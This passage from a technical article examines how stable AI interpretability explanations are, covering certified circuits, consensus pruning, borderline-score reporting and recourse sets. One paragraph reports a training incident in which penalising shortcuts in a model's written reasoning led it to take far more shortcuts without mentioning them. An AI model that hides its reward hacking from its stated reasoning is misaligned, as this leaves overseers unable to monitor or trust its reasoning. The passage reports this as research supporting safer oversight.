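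The researchers chose their settings using the texts in this table. On other texts, rank stabilisation raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 percentage points, from 0.467 to 0.555. It raised sensitivity by only 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and lowered it by 0.8 on Gemma 2 9B, a difference small enough to be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the share of near-ties indicates how much room there is to improve. That fits Gemma, where the share was 19%. Qwen had many more near-ties, but its rare features were already stable.

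Some of the gain may come from features becoming active more often on any text. In a separate measurement, the share of active features that stayed active on the correct paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755. The gap between this share and the share that stayed active on a mismatched paraphrase barely changed, from 0.238 to 0.248, so the mismatched share must also have risen, from about 0.45 to 0.51. Staying active on the wrong text doesn't make a feature more useful to an auditor, so a developer who uses this remedy should check both shares.

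Training an SAE does not change the model it explains. But a model writes its own chain of thought, so penalizing that explanation also trains the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts reach the model's written reasoning during training. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

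That penalty targeted shortcuts, not stability, so it bears on flips only by analogy. A model that loses reward whenever its stated reasons change could learn to write the same reasons every time, regardless of what drives its answer. Until someone tests this, it is safer to measure the stability of written reasons than to train for it.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate guarantees that something stays the same under every change up to a stated size, although some certificates hold only with high probability. Several recent methods certify explanations, but they differ in what they guarantee will stay the same and in which changes they cover.

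| Certificate | What stays the same | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Certified saliency map | Whether the map cites a given pixel | The image, by a small amount |
| Certified circuit | Whether the circuit includes a given component | A few of the examples used to find the circuit |
| Input-robust circuit | The close match between one circuit's output and the model's | The input, within a fixed distance |
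| Stable attribution | The model's prediction from the cited features | The list of cited features, by adding a few more |

Only the first guarantees against flips themselves. The software explains many noisy copies of an image and certifies a pixel as cited or uncited if nearly all their explanations agree. The guarantee covers the map that combines these results, not the explanation of any single copy.

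Anani and colleagues use a similar vote for circuits. They delete each example from the dataset with probability p, find a circuit from the remaining examples, and repeat this 1,000 times. They include a component if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the circuits and exclude it if it is absent from more than a fraction τ. Any other component counts as undecided and is also left out of the final circuit.

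Suppose someone then replaces r of the examples. Whenever the random deletion happens to remove all r of them, the replacement can't affect the circuit, and this happens with probability pʳ. The replacement can therefore lower a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that starts above τ keeps its majority for up to

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

changes, where the brackets mean rounding down. For image models, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. One changed example could still lower a component's share from 95% to 55%. The formula thus appears to guarantee a majority, and a new run that requires 95% could still call the component undecided.

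A guarantee that covers more changed examples requires deleting more of the data. To cover five, p has to be about 0.89, so each run uses only about a ninth of the data. With large datasets, Anani and colleagues certified up to 59 changes. But paraphrasing every prompt changes every example, which is usually far more than the guarantee covers.

On ImageNet, the certified circuits reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the components, while ordinary circuits reached 83% with 70% of the components. On three language tasks, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary circuits with 38% to 75% fewer connections. Finding the certified circuits took about 2.4 times as long.

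Input-robust circuits deal with changes to the input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, join a model and one of its circuits into a single network with a shared input. A verification program then tries to prove that for every input z within ε of the original, the two outputs differ by at most δ:

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ,

where f_C is the circuit, with the rest of the model fixed at constant values, and f_G is the full model.

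A search on a neighbouring input could still return a different circuit. One of the paper's examples is a model with six components that outputs the second of two binary inputs. The first component can compute this alone, and so can the second and fourth together. These two circuits have no components in common, yet both would pass verification on every possible input. The certificate is still useful against flips, because it justifies citing the same circuit throughout the certified region instead of searching for a new one each time. The main limit is that, as Anani and colleagues point out, this kind of verification works only for small models, such as classifiers of handwritten digits or traffic signs.

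Jin and colleagues keep the input fixed and add features to the list. In one example, the pixels that LIME cited were enough for a vision model to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but with three more patches of the same photo, the model saw a coral reef. An explanation is "hard stable" at radius r if adding up to r features never changes the prediction. The "soft" version reports how often the prediction survives:

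τᵣ = P( same prediction after adding up to r random features ).

Here τᵣ is a rate, unlike the voting threshold τ above. About 740 samples are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Proving hard stability is much more difficult. If 59 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, the tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than 5% of additions change it. Even a hard-stable list can flip when the input changes, because the guarantee covers the prediction, not the choice of features.

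### Consensus over several settings

The pruning thresholds for attribution graphs are arbitrary, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, so some connections appear in an explanation only because of the researcher's settings. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes the same graph with several settings and counts how often each connection survives. Connections that survive every time form the core, those that survive at least half the time are "contingent" (possible alternative routes), and the rest count as noise.

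If each setting is stricter than the last on both nodes and connections, the core is whatever the strictest one keeps, and the other settings add nothing. Parekh therefore combined strict limits on nodes with loose limits on connections in some settings, and did the reverse in others.

With nine such settings, the average overlap between two circuits for the same prompt was only 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. The core was about a fortieth the size of all the circuits combined, but its connections carried 81% of the graph's total influence in Gemma and 89% in Llama. Parekh also copied the activity of the core's nodes from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output 57% as far towards that answer as copying every node in the combined circuits did. Copying an equal number of random nodes moved it 20% as far. The procedure added 5.5% to the computing time.

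The experiments varied the settings but not the prompt, so they don't show that the core survives a paraphrase. It may well survive one, because the core's connections are probably strong, and strong components tend to have large margins. In a larger test, connections that survived every setting had about 70 times the average influence of those that survived only one. The experiments also used short factual prompts and two small models.

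A method that keeps only what every run selects can drop parts the model needs when the model contains redundancy. If half the runs select edge A and half select edge B, the method drops both, even though the model needs one of them. The good accuracy of the certified circuits suggests that this was not a serious problem in those tests. A researcher can check for it by running the consensus circuit on its own. If the circuit fails, the researcher can look for such pairs among the contingent connections and cite them as "A or B".

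### Leaving the flip in place and telling the reader

For the fifteen near-cutoff flips in the audit, the easiest remedy is to show more of the scores. The explanation of the moderation example could read "threat 0.61, insult 0.42, sarcasm 0.40", with a line after the second concept to mark the cutoff. After the synonym swap, insult and sarcasm trade places across the line, but readers can see that the scores have barely changed.

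Readers who don't want numbers can have three grades instead. With a band of width b on each side of the cutoff t, a concept is

- cited if its score is at least t + b,
- borderline if its score is between t − b and t + b,
- left out if its score is t − b or lower.

With b = 0.02, the explanation in the moderation example cites threat and marks insult and sarcasm as borderline, both before and after the swap. This removes the flip from the report without changing the scores.

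The grades have boundaries of their own, so a small change can still move a concept from cited to borderline. But to go from cited to left out, it has to move by at least 2b relative to the cutoff. If every score has Lipschitz constant L, an input change of size r moves a score by at most Lr and the cutoff by at most Lr, so no change smaller than

r = b / L

can do this. The cost is a longer and vaguer list. With b = 0.3, all four concepts in the moderation example would be borderline and the explanation would say nothing. A sensible b is about as large as the score changes that the tester sees on reruns and harmless paraphrases, fixed before anyone reads the explanations.

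Near-ties are one reason to list alternatives. Another is that when an explanation has to tell people how to change a decision, a continuous answer can be impossible if it must name a single direction. Fokkema and colleagues therefore suggest returning the whole set of directions that work. Take the model x² again, and suppose a person needs an output of at least 1 and can change x by up to 1.2.

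| Starting point | Directions that work |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | Right |
| 0.1 | Right or left |
| −0.1 | Right or left |
| −0.3 | Left |

Someone who moves from 0.3 to −0.3 first gains an option and later loses one, and no small step replaces "right" with "left". Mathematicians call this upper hemi-continuity, which means that a sufficiently small step never adds an option far from all the options at the starting point. At exactly 0.2 both directions work, so a small step from there can only remove one.

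This eases the impossibility theorem but does not remove every jump. "Left" still vanishes abruptly just above 0.2, so the set fails a stricter test, continuity in the Hausdorff metric, which also counts lost options. Separate scores for the two directions avoid even that jump. For starting points between −1 and 1, let

right(x) = max(0, 0.2 + x) and left(x) = max(0, 0.2 − x).

Both scores change continuously, a positive score always marks a direction that works, and everyone has at least one positive score. At zero, both scores are 0.2, whereas SmoothGrad's single arrow has length zero and so indicates no direction. This approach works only if there is a stretch where both directions work. If the person can move by exactly 1, that stretch shrinks to a single point, where continuous scores would both have to be zero.

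Fokkema and colleagues call their ideas about sets preliminary. They also consider ignoring the problem, since the points where the best advice changes abruptly may be rare. They reject this because everyone close to such a point has near neighbours who receive very different advice. They think recourse matters more than stability if developers have to choose between the two.
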